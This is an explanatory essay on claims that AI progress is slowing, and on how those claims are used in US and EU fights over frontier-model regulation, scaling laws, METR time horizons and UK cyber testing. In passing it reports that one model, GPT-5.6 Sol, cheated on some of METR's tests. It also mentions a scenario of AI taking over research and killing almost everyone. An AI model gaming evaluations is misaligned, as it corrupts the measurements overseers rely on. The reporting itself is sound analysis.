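# Claims that AI progress is slowing, and their use in policy fights in the United States and the European Union

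## What is a slowdown claim, and how does it become an argument about law?

Since 2023, lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have been deciding what duties to place on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. People on every side of those disputes base arguments on how fast the technology is improving. A slowdown claim is a statement that AI capabilities are improving more slowly than before, or soon will be. Such a claim is not itself a policy recommendation, but advocates regularly cite one when they want to drop a bill, delay a rule, loosen controls on chip exports or take more time to legislate properly.

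### How training works and what scaling laws measure

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text, images or sound from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. More recently, developers have also built "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computing at the time of use. Before then, most came from making pre-training bigger.

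While a model trains, developers track its loss, a number for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws. For computing power, with model size chosen to suit and data in good supply, the fitted curve was

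L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the amount of training computation and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data. The exponent is very small. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, roughly a million times as much.

Diminishing returns have been part of the scaling laws from the beginning, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. Each further unit of computing power, data or money brings a smaller improvement than the last, so a company whose new model cost far more than the old one and improved by less may be seeing exactly what the curve predicts. The curve also has to flatten somewhere, since language contains some randomness that no model can predict, and the trend might break down sooner. Dario Amodei, a co-author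 of the 2020 paper and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the word "laws" a misnomer in 2024. NDTV reported that he would bet on the trend continuing but was not certain it would.

Loss is also a poor guide to how useful or harmful a model can be. The 2020 paper left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on practical tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance followed a clean trend with pre-training loss in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise reports that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability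 as long as the training data stays the same, though developers have good reason to change their data from one model to the next.

The size of a technical improvement doesn't always match its practical effect. OpenAI discontinued its model GPT-4.5 although, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws. Conversely, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has warned that a fairly small improvement might "unlock" a valuable or risky capability.

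Lawmakers have still relied on these regularities. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that computation can serve as a rough first filter for models that deserve testing and reporting, because scaling laws connect computation to capability, and capability is connected to potential harm. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.

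Claims about pace bear on these thresholds because the thresholds are fixed and count only the computing used in training. If training runs keep growing, more models will exceed them. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) was 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. If the gains come instead from computing at the time of use, the thresholds will not reflect them. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that thresholds remain useful for identifying models to examine, but do not govern what happens after training ends.

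### Five claims that people run together

In late 2024 Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the news agency AFP that the pursuit of AGI had always been unrealistic and that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to hit a limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Either of her two claims could be true without the other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" the same autumn without elaborating, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* noted. Readers could take him to be denying either claim, or something else. People use the word "slowdown" for at least five separate claims.

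Few people assert outright that AI has reached a plateau, meaning that its capabilities have stopped improving. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a future in which progress stalls from one in which it slows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts these scenarios and gives a precedent for each. The precedent for stalling is the speed of airliners, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The precedent for slowing is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s but continued. Most slowdown claims are of the second kind. For example, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, and places recent models on the curve's nearly straight middle stretch. It expressly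 leaves open whether a plateau will follow. On a straight line, the yearly gain stays the same size and only the percentage growth falls, so whether this counts as slowing depends on what one expected.

One slowdown claim is that returns to pre-training, one stage of development, are diminishing. In November 2024 several outlets reported that the leading companies' next models were improving less than hoped. Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) gathered these reports. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that post-training and reasoning were still producing gains. It compared the situation to the car industry some fifteen years earlier, when improvements to combustion engines were slowing just as the first hybrids and electric cars came to market.

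The claim that AGI is not near is about how far away AGI is, not how fast models are improving. Someone who thinks AGI needs a quite different method can believe it while seeing current models improve quickly at programming. Someone else may think AGI is close but that the remaining progress will be slow.

*No self-improving take-off is under way.* In a take-off, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* distinguishes between progress that has slowed, continued or taken off, so ruling out a take-off does not show that progress has slowed. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon fit into two, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. Those estimates predate the models of 2026. Even if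 the experts' estimate is right, the remaining 80% covers both continued progress and a slowdown.

*Rival models are converging.* This claim compares companies at a single date, so it doesn't show how fast AI is progressing. A lagging company can catch up by distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, even while the leader keeps improving. CFG expected problems in pre-training to push companies further apart, because each would keep its own workaround secret.

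Arithmetic shows how easily two of these come apart. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and fails the whole task at its first mistake. It finishes t steps with probability p^t. The length of task it completes half the time is therefore ln(0.5) / ln(p). Now take four invented models, each costing ten times as much to train as the one before and making half as many errors:

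| Model | Training cost | Accuracy per step | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 99% | 69 steps |
| B | $100 million | 99.5% | 138 steps |
| C | $1 billion | 99.75% | 277 steps |
| D | $10 billion | 99.875% | 554 steps |

Each generation of the model costs ten times as much as the last, while accuracy rises by half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth. These are diminishing returns but not a plateau, because the length of task the model can manage doubles with every generation.

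Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, which takes no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, and the larger ones stayed accurate for much longer than the smaller ones. But the error rate did not stay constant. Models that had already made mistakes went on to make more, except for those that reasoned before answering.

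CSET's estimate for a short programming test shows diminishing returns. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to about 80%, and reaching 90% would take $1 trillion. CSET added that users had already beaten those figures by applying existing models more cleverly.

Diminishing returns slow progress only if inputs stop growing fast enough to offset them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computation in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and that more efficient methods add a gain of two to six times. Combined, these are equivalent to ten to thirty times more computation each year, enough to advance at least one row in the table. The weak point is funding, since the report puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about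 $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, with uncertain returns for investors.

### A forecast and a policy with the same name

The press uses "slowdown" for two different things. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), an article published by Georgetown Law, uses the word to mean that larger training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains. The headline of an Associated Press story, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), ended with the words "on AI slowdown", which referred to companies agreeing to hold back their own work. This second kind of slowdown is a deliberate policy, and its supporters also call it pausing or pacing.

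People who claim that AI progress is slowing seldom call for a deliberate slowdown. Those who do call for one, as several heads of AI companies did in September 2026, mostly do so because they think progress is dangerously fast. Someone who believes progress is already slowing has less reason to want it slowed further. A poll or headline about support for "an AI slowdown" therefore doesn't show how fast anyone thinks the technology is moving.

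### From pace to policy

An argument that runs from the pace of AI to a law has three parts, and speakers usually leave the middle one out. A common version goes like this:

1. AI capabilities are improving more slowly than before.
2. The dangers that a frontier law addresses will come only from models far more capable than today's.
3. So the law can wait.

The second line is the linking premise, which connects the claim about pace to the conclusion about policy. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, however good the evidence for the first line. It can also be challenged separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers released models with additional safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If that worry was justified, some of the danger already existed, and slower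 progress afterwards would not remove it.

The same slowdown claim can support different policies, depending on the premise that links them. An article in City Journal argues that progress is gradually slowing, though it has not "hit a wall," because the remaining problems are the hardest, and then turns directly to the cost to companies of complying with AI regulation. The unstated premise is presumably that a technology losing momentum is less able to bear that burden. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, also takes a plateau seriously but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that during a lull, politicians lose interest while chips get cheaper and more people come to depend on AI, so when progress resumes, it is faster and its failures do more damage. He concludes that governments should start building expertise now,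 because they need the quiet years to do it. CFG, which accepted only that progress from pre-training might be slowing, wanted regulators to reconsider whether compute thresholds should also count the compute used to run a model.

Claims of very fast progress can also be used to argue for opposite policies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei contrasts the speed of AI progress with the slowness of political institutions and wants the institutions to move faster. An opponent could agree about the speed and reply that any rule written today will be out of date before it takes effect.

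The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may be ineffective or harmful, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Slower progress makes waiting less risky, which is a reason to delay legislation. It also makes a rule drafted now more likely to fit the technology when it comes into force, which is a reason to legislate. Evidence about the pace of progress is therefore not enough to settle whether to legislate now.

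Each dispute therefore raises three separate questions: whether the claim about pace was true, whether it supported the policy, and why the speaker made it. They are separate because a speaker can sincerely make a forecast that turns out wrong, or make an accurate one that has no bearing on the policy.

The main disputes, by date:

- November to December 2023, Brussels: whether the AI Act should bind general-purpose models.
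- February to September 2024, California: SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models.
- May to July 2025, Washington: a proposed ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws.
- From 2025, Washington: the sale of advanced AI chips to China.
- From November 2025, Brussels: the proposal to delay parts of the AI Act.
- September 2026, United States: calls from AI companies for a coordinated, deliberate slowdown.

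## If models are reaching their limits, is regulation unnecessary?

The broadest conclusion people draw from claims of a slowdown is that frontier AI needs no special rules. If models have little room left to improve, a law written for far more powerful successors imposes costs on companies to guard against systems that aren't coming. Opponents of AI regulation made this argument after disappointments in November 2024 and August 2025. White House officials made a related argument that is easy to confuse with this one.

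### The argument from S-curves

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, carried the fullest version. The article attacks *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills almost everyone in 2030. Its author also writes the newsletter From the New World, which published another version of the argument, so the two texts amount to one voice. The reasoning runs as follows:

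1. Research fields advance quickly at first and then slow down, as happened with antibiotics, railways and computer processors. Plotted over time, progress looks like a flattened S.
2. In AI, the unsolved problems are getting harder faster than the tools are getting better.
3. Early evidence suggests that AI has already passed the turn in the curve.
4. The case for licensing AI developers and restricting their computing power assumes that progress will keep compounding.
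5. Such rules therefore impose real costs to prevent an imaginary danger.

The author writes that "progress is slowing, not accelerating." He thinks lawmakers may do more harm than the technology does if they treat "science fiction" as fact.

The claim about harder problems draws on the economist Robin Hanson, whom the article quotes. Suppose that each task needs a certain amount of computing power before a machine can do it, and that these amounts follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The share of tasks that machines can do is then

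share = Φ((ln C − μ) / σ)

where C is the available computing power, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of what the median task needs, and σ is the spread. If C grows exponentially, ln C rises in a straight line. Starting from the median, the first σ of growth adds 34 percentage points to the share, the next adds 14 and the one after that adds 2.

In Hanson's model, progress speeds up before the median, with steps of 2, then 14, then 34 points, and slows down after it. The model is therefore as consistent with acceleration as with a slowdown, depending on where AI now stands. The article offers only "preliminary evidence" on that question, which it does not describe. The model also doesn't show which tasks are dangerous. AI might be able to break into a computer network well before it can do the hardest tasks on the curve.

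The article had a point about where the AI Futures Project was heading. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. But an argument against a plan of that size doesn't apply to every smaller one. Someone can reject a delay of many years and still want developers to test their models and report what they find.

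### Two disappointments

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all getting smaller returns from expensive new models. Much of this came from unnamed insiders describing models that outsiders could not examine.

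*Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns*, published in From the New World, credits the Bloomberg story with turning opinion in a week. It says that supporters of AI safety laws had rested their whole case on the claim that scaling would never reach diminishing returns, and that this claim had now collapsed. It argues that the right question had always been whether AI research was going too slowly, and whether American law was part of the reason.

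But the reports were about pre-training. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months earlier, and that model's gains came mostly from a different stage of development. Supporters of regulation could also accept diminishing returns, which had been part of the scaling laws since 2020. To justify a law covering the most expensive models, they needed to argue only that some of those models might be dangerous.

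GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The next day, Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* described a lukewarm reception. The model did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 on several programming tests, and significantly worse than xAI's Grok 4 on a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. François Fleuret of Meta wrote that "just scaling up is coming to an end." Gary Marcus, who criticises scaling but favours regulation, saw diminishing returns.

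The launch was a poor test of scaling, though. According to Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pre-training computation, but the step to GPT-5 did not. The launch therefore could not show what another hundredfold increase would achieve. A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI had already discontinued GPT-4.5 and might have stopped making models bigger because the gains no longer justified the cost. Even that would show only that one method of improving models had become too expensive.

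OpenAI also handled the release badly. It had trouble with the software that chose which model answered each question, and it tightly limited use. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things." A week after the launch, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would come to believe AI progress was slowing and lose their sense of urgency.

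On the Saturday after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong," as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong." One model release can't prove that. At most, GPT-5 was evidence against AGI arriving within months, which doesn't make regulation unnecessary, because a law takes years to draft, pass and enforce.

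Sacks was more careful than many summaries of his post suggest. He wrote, "None of this is to gainsay the progress," and praised strong improvements in quality, usability and price. He argued that no single model had begun to improve itself and leave the others behind, which is a claim about take-off and convergence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, a blog post endorsing his view, reproduces his post in full.

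### Was progress slowing?

The measurement that both sides cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

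ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates α and β for each model. Setting p to one half makes the left side zero, so the model's 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The figure measures how hard a task the model can do. It isn't the length of time the model can work unattended.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

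METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Council on Foreign Relations later cited two studies that put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models:

| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
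| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but they show how little GPT-5 departed from the trend. Between o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI's horizon grew by half in just under four months, equivalent to doubling every six and a half months. That was slightly faster than the long-run trend and slower than the more recent one. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" at the time. Users were disappointed because they had expected more than an ordinary improvement.

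*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the strongest technical case against METR's reading. It fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at June 6, 2025. The sigmoid fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

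Ge and colleagues themselves warn that this comparison is unfair. METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The fit by Ge and colleagues minimises errors in the horizon itself, so the few most recent models largely determine the result. Both fits were judged on the data used to produce them.

Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a forecast, but it can be tested against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. Around June 2025, the inflection point of this curve, leading models had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so the implied ceiling is between three and four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above that, although its margin of error ranged from under two hours to more than 20. The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was at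 least four times the ceiling.

Their more elaborate model treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first curve passed its turning point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. They also prove that when several S-curves with staggered turning points are multiplied together, the product keeps growing rapidly until the last one turns, then levels off. This gives the sceptical case a mechanism for how progress could slow. On this view, exponential progress lasts as long as researchers keep finding new methods, and past breakthroughs do not guarantee another.

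This two-part model agreed with METR's trend until about July 2026 and then predicted a plateau. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is evidence against a plateau. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows a similar rate, with horizons growing from GPT-5's two and a quarter hours to a 40-hour week in 15 months, or about four doublings.

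*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, by Ge and colleagues, kept its claim that the inflection point had passed in the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It also called for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts, and the events of 2026 give that call some support. METR had rejected S-curves because it saw no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR's conclusion held up, but the doubling since 2024 was also much faster than its own seven-month trend.

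### How far to trust the measurements

METR's figures are now less certain than the clean line on its chart suggests. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks METR used to test Claude Mythos Preview take a person 16 hours or more. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

The model GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure in June, because it cheated on some of the tests. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

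Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the observed horizons. If anything, their finding makes the recent gains more impressive, since GPT-4's horizon of four minutes was within the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult, and GPT-5's was well beyond it.

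A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that software can check, so they leave out other kinds of work. In 2025 METR found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because of gaps in testing and poor overall quality. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

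Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best current use of this gap by comparing forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. An extrapolation of METR's chart implied that by September 2026 the best models could do tasks that take people 26.7 hours, with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

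Naam acknowledges several objections, including that the index behind the extrapolation may not suit this use and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat a METR horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job. But it doesn't show that capabilities have stopped improving, and Naam calls them impressive.

This matters a great deal for forecasts about employment or automated research, but it is much less reassuring for computer security. Developers have made their fastest gains on tasks where a machine can check the answer, and a break-in is one of these because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't.

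In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had struggled to measure in June, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest break-in took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

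The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result doesn't mean that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. But the older model failed under the same conditions, so they can't alone explain the improvement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

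Other evaluators saw a similar jump. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its easy challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges, it rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

The sceptics of 2024 were partly right on the main factual premise, since returns to pre-training do seem to have disappointed the companies. But their conclusion was wrong, because overall progress continued and, on the best available measures, got faster.

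### Would slower progress make AI safe?

Even if the sceptics had also been right about pace, the harm from AI could still have grown. The danger from a technology depends on what it can do and how many people use it, and a slowdown claim concerns only how quickly its abilities are changing. If models had stopped improving in August 2025, they would have kept their existing abilities, and companies would have gone on building them into more products. If the chance of harm per use stayed the same, ten times as many uses would cause ten times as much harm.

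That same month, lawmakers were responding to problems that did not depend on whether the next model would be better than the last. *Transformer* noted in its issue on the GPT-5 launch that Reuters had obtained an internal Meta document permitting chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A Meta chatbot had also invited a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man to New York, and he died after falling on the way. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta. Illinois had just banned AI from providing mental health services.

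The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of large technology companies, agrees with Krishnan and other White House officials that talk of imminent AGI is a distraction, but wants more regulation as a result. It argues that such talk gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives.

A sceptic can rightly reply that rules on children's chatbots or automated therapy are not frontier laws, and that a compute threshold would not have protected the man on his way to New York. Present harms show that some regulation is needed, but not that the most capable models need their own rules. The argument for those rules requires a danger that comes specifically from capable models, and computer intrusion is now the clearest candidate. In 2025 the evidence for it was weaker, and a reasonable person could have found it insufficient.

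### Does the absence of a take-off matter for misuse?

Part of Sacks's argument is valid. If one company's model had begun rapidly improving itself, its rivals would have fallen far behind. Instead, several companies kept overtaking one another, so no such take-off was under way in August 2025. Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change."

More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive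 evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the wider estimate of how much faster capabilities were advancing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had told investors only that it might do so imminently.

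Even a doubling of speed doesn't show that a take-off will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the feedback loop between better models and faster research. Progress can keep accelerating without more computing power only if the loop as a whole strengthens itself, and it could still stall if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments. Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion was somewhat more likely but "far from inevitable." Sacks's doubts about a take-off are therefore weaker but still reasonable.

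The case for rules against misuse doesn't depend on a take-off. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a capable enough model whose safeguards fail, whether or not that model is far ahead of its competitors. Several of the developments Sacks found reassuring make misuse harder to control. He expected open models, which anyone can download and modify, to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. If he is right, dangerous abilities will reach many more people soon after they first appear.

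The AI Security Institute's testing partly supports this. In 2025 it found that open models were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and its later trends report found a narrower gap. The institute cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps so quickly. Capabilities also spread across companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, after one from Anthropic, and that the institute concluded the gains were not confined to one model family.

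Convergence does support another of the sceptics' arguments. If capable open models are available from China, an American law can't stop criminals from using them, and it may slow the companies whose tools defenders use. Google's AI, for example, had found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software by August 2025. The usual reply is that a lead of several months over open models is valuable because it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before those models catch up. How much a frontier law would achieve depends on the size of that lead and whether defenders use it.

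Sacks also had a serious reason for welcoming competition that doesn't depend on how fast AI is improving. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power, and he thought several strong companies made that less likely. A licensing system that only the largest companies could afford would weaken that competition.

### What the rules would cost, and who has been wrong

The sceptics' most practical argument is that complying with regulation is expensive. City Journal cites an estimate by Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, that existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. He also found that complying with one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. Such costs are largely fixed, so they burden small companies most and protect established ones.

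To see what a slowdown changes, let q be the yearly chance that a frontier model causes a disaster, L the loss if it does, r the share of the risk that a law would remove, and C the law's yearly cost. The law is worth having if

q × r × L > C

Evidence of slower progress lowers q, the yearly probability of a disaster. In a hypothetical case, the disaster would cost $1 trillion and a law would cut its probability by a tenth. If the law's yearly cost were Rinehart's low figure, its benefits would exceed its cost at any q above 4%. At his high figure they never would, because q would have to exceed 177%. A law costing $100 million a year would break even at a q of 0.1%.

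The cost of the law can matter far more than modest changes in the pace of AI, and the estimates City Journal cites are a poor guide to that cost. They cover regulation affecting tens of thousands of companies, and the article notes that current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data, "not AI specifically." A frontier law would apply to a small number of very large developers. If it were badly designed, r would be low and the law would be a waste even if it cost little.

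From the New World warns that interest groups and agencies can outlive the arguments that created them, so they can keep their power after losing the debate. If that is right, legislators can't count on repealing a law that turns out to be unnecessary. Failing to pass a necessary law can also have lasting effects, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Sceptics can also point to failed predictions. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later it was writing far less than that across the industry. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on a standard programming test by the end of August 2025, but the best score that month was about 75%, according to tdko, a commenter on an online forum. The scenario's curve also reached four-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, the same commenter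 noted, but GPT-5 reached only 25-minute tasks.

Forecasts have also been too cautious. In early May 2026, leading superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected the best 80% horizon to reach three or four hours by the end of the year. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* reported that Claude Mythos reached that range the same month. For that milestone, *AI 2027* was about five months too early and the superforecasters were about seven months too late. Both errors are shorter than the time most legislatures need to pass a law.

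## What does it mean to call rules for frontier models premature?

An opponent of a law on frontier models can accept that AI may one day need such rules and still object that they have come too early. Opponents said this repeatedly about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar case in Brussels in 2023.

The word "premature" covers three different objections. The first is that models cannot yet do the dangerous things the law is supposed to prevent. Claims of a slowdown support this objection directly, because slower progress puts the danger further off. The second is that nobody yet knows how to test a model for danger, so companies can't comply with a law that requires testing. The third is that the industry is too young to bear the cost. The second and third objections don't depend on progress being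 slow. If anything, fast progress makes testing harder, since tests go out of date sooner.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill passed the California Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, so critics writing at different times that summer were sometimes attacking different versions.

The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a newsletter post, explains that developers had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Their duties came in stages:

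- Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024).
- Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the developer had to keep the results for as long as the model was available, plus five years.
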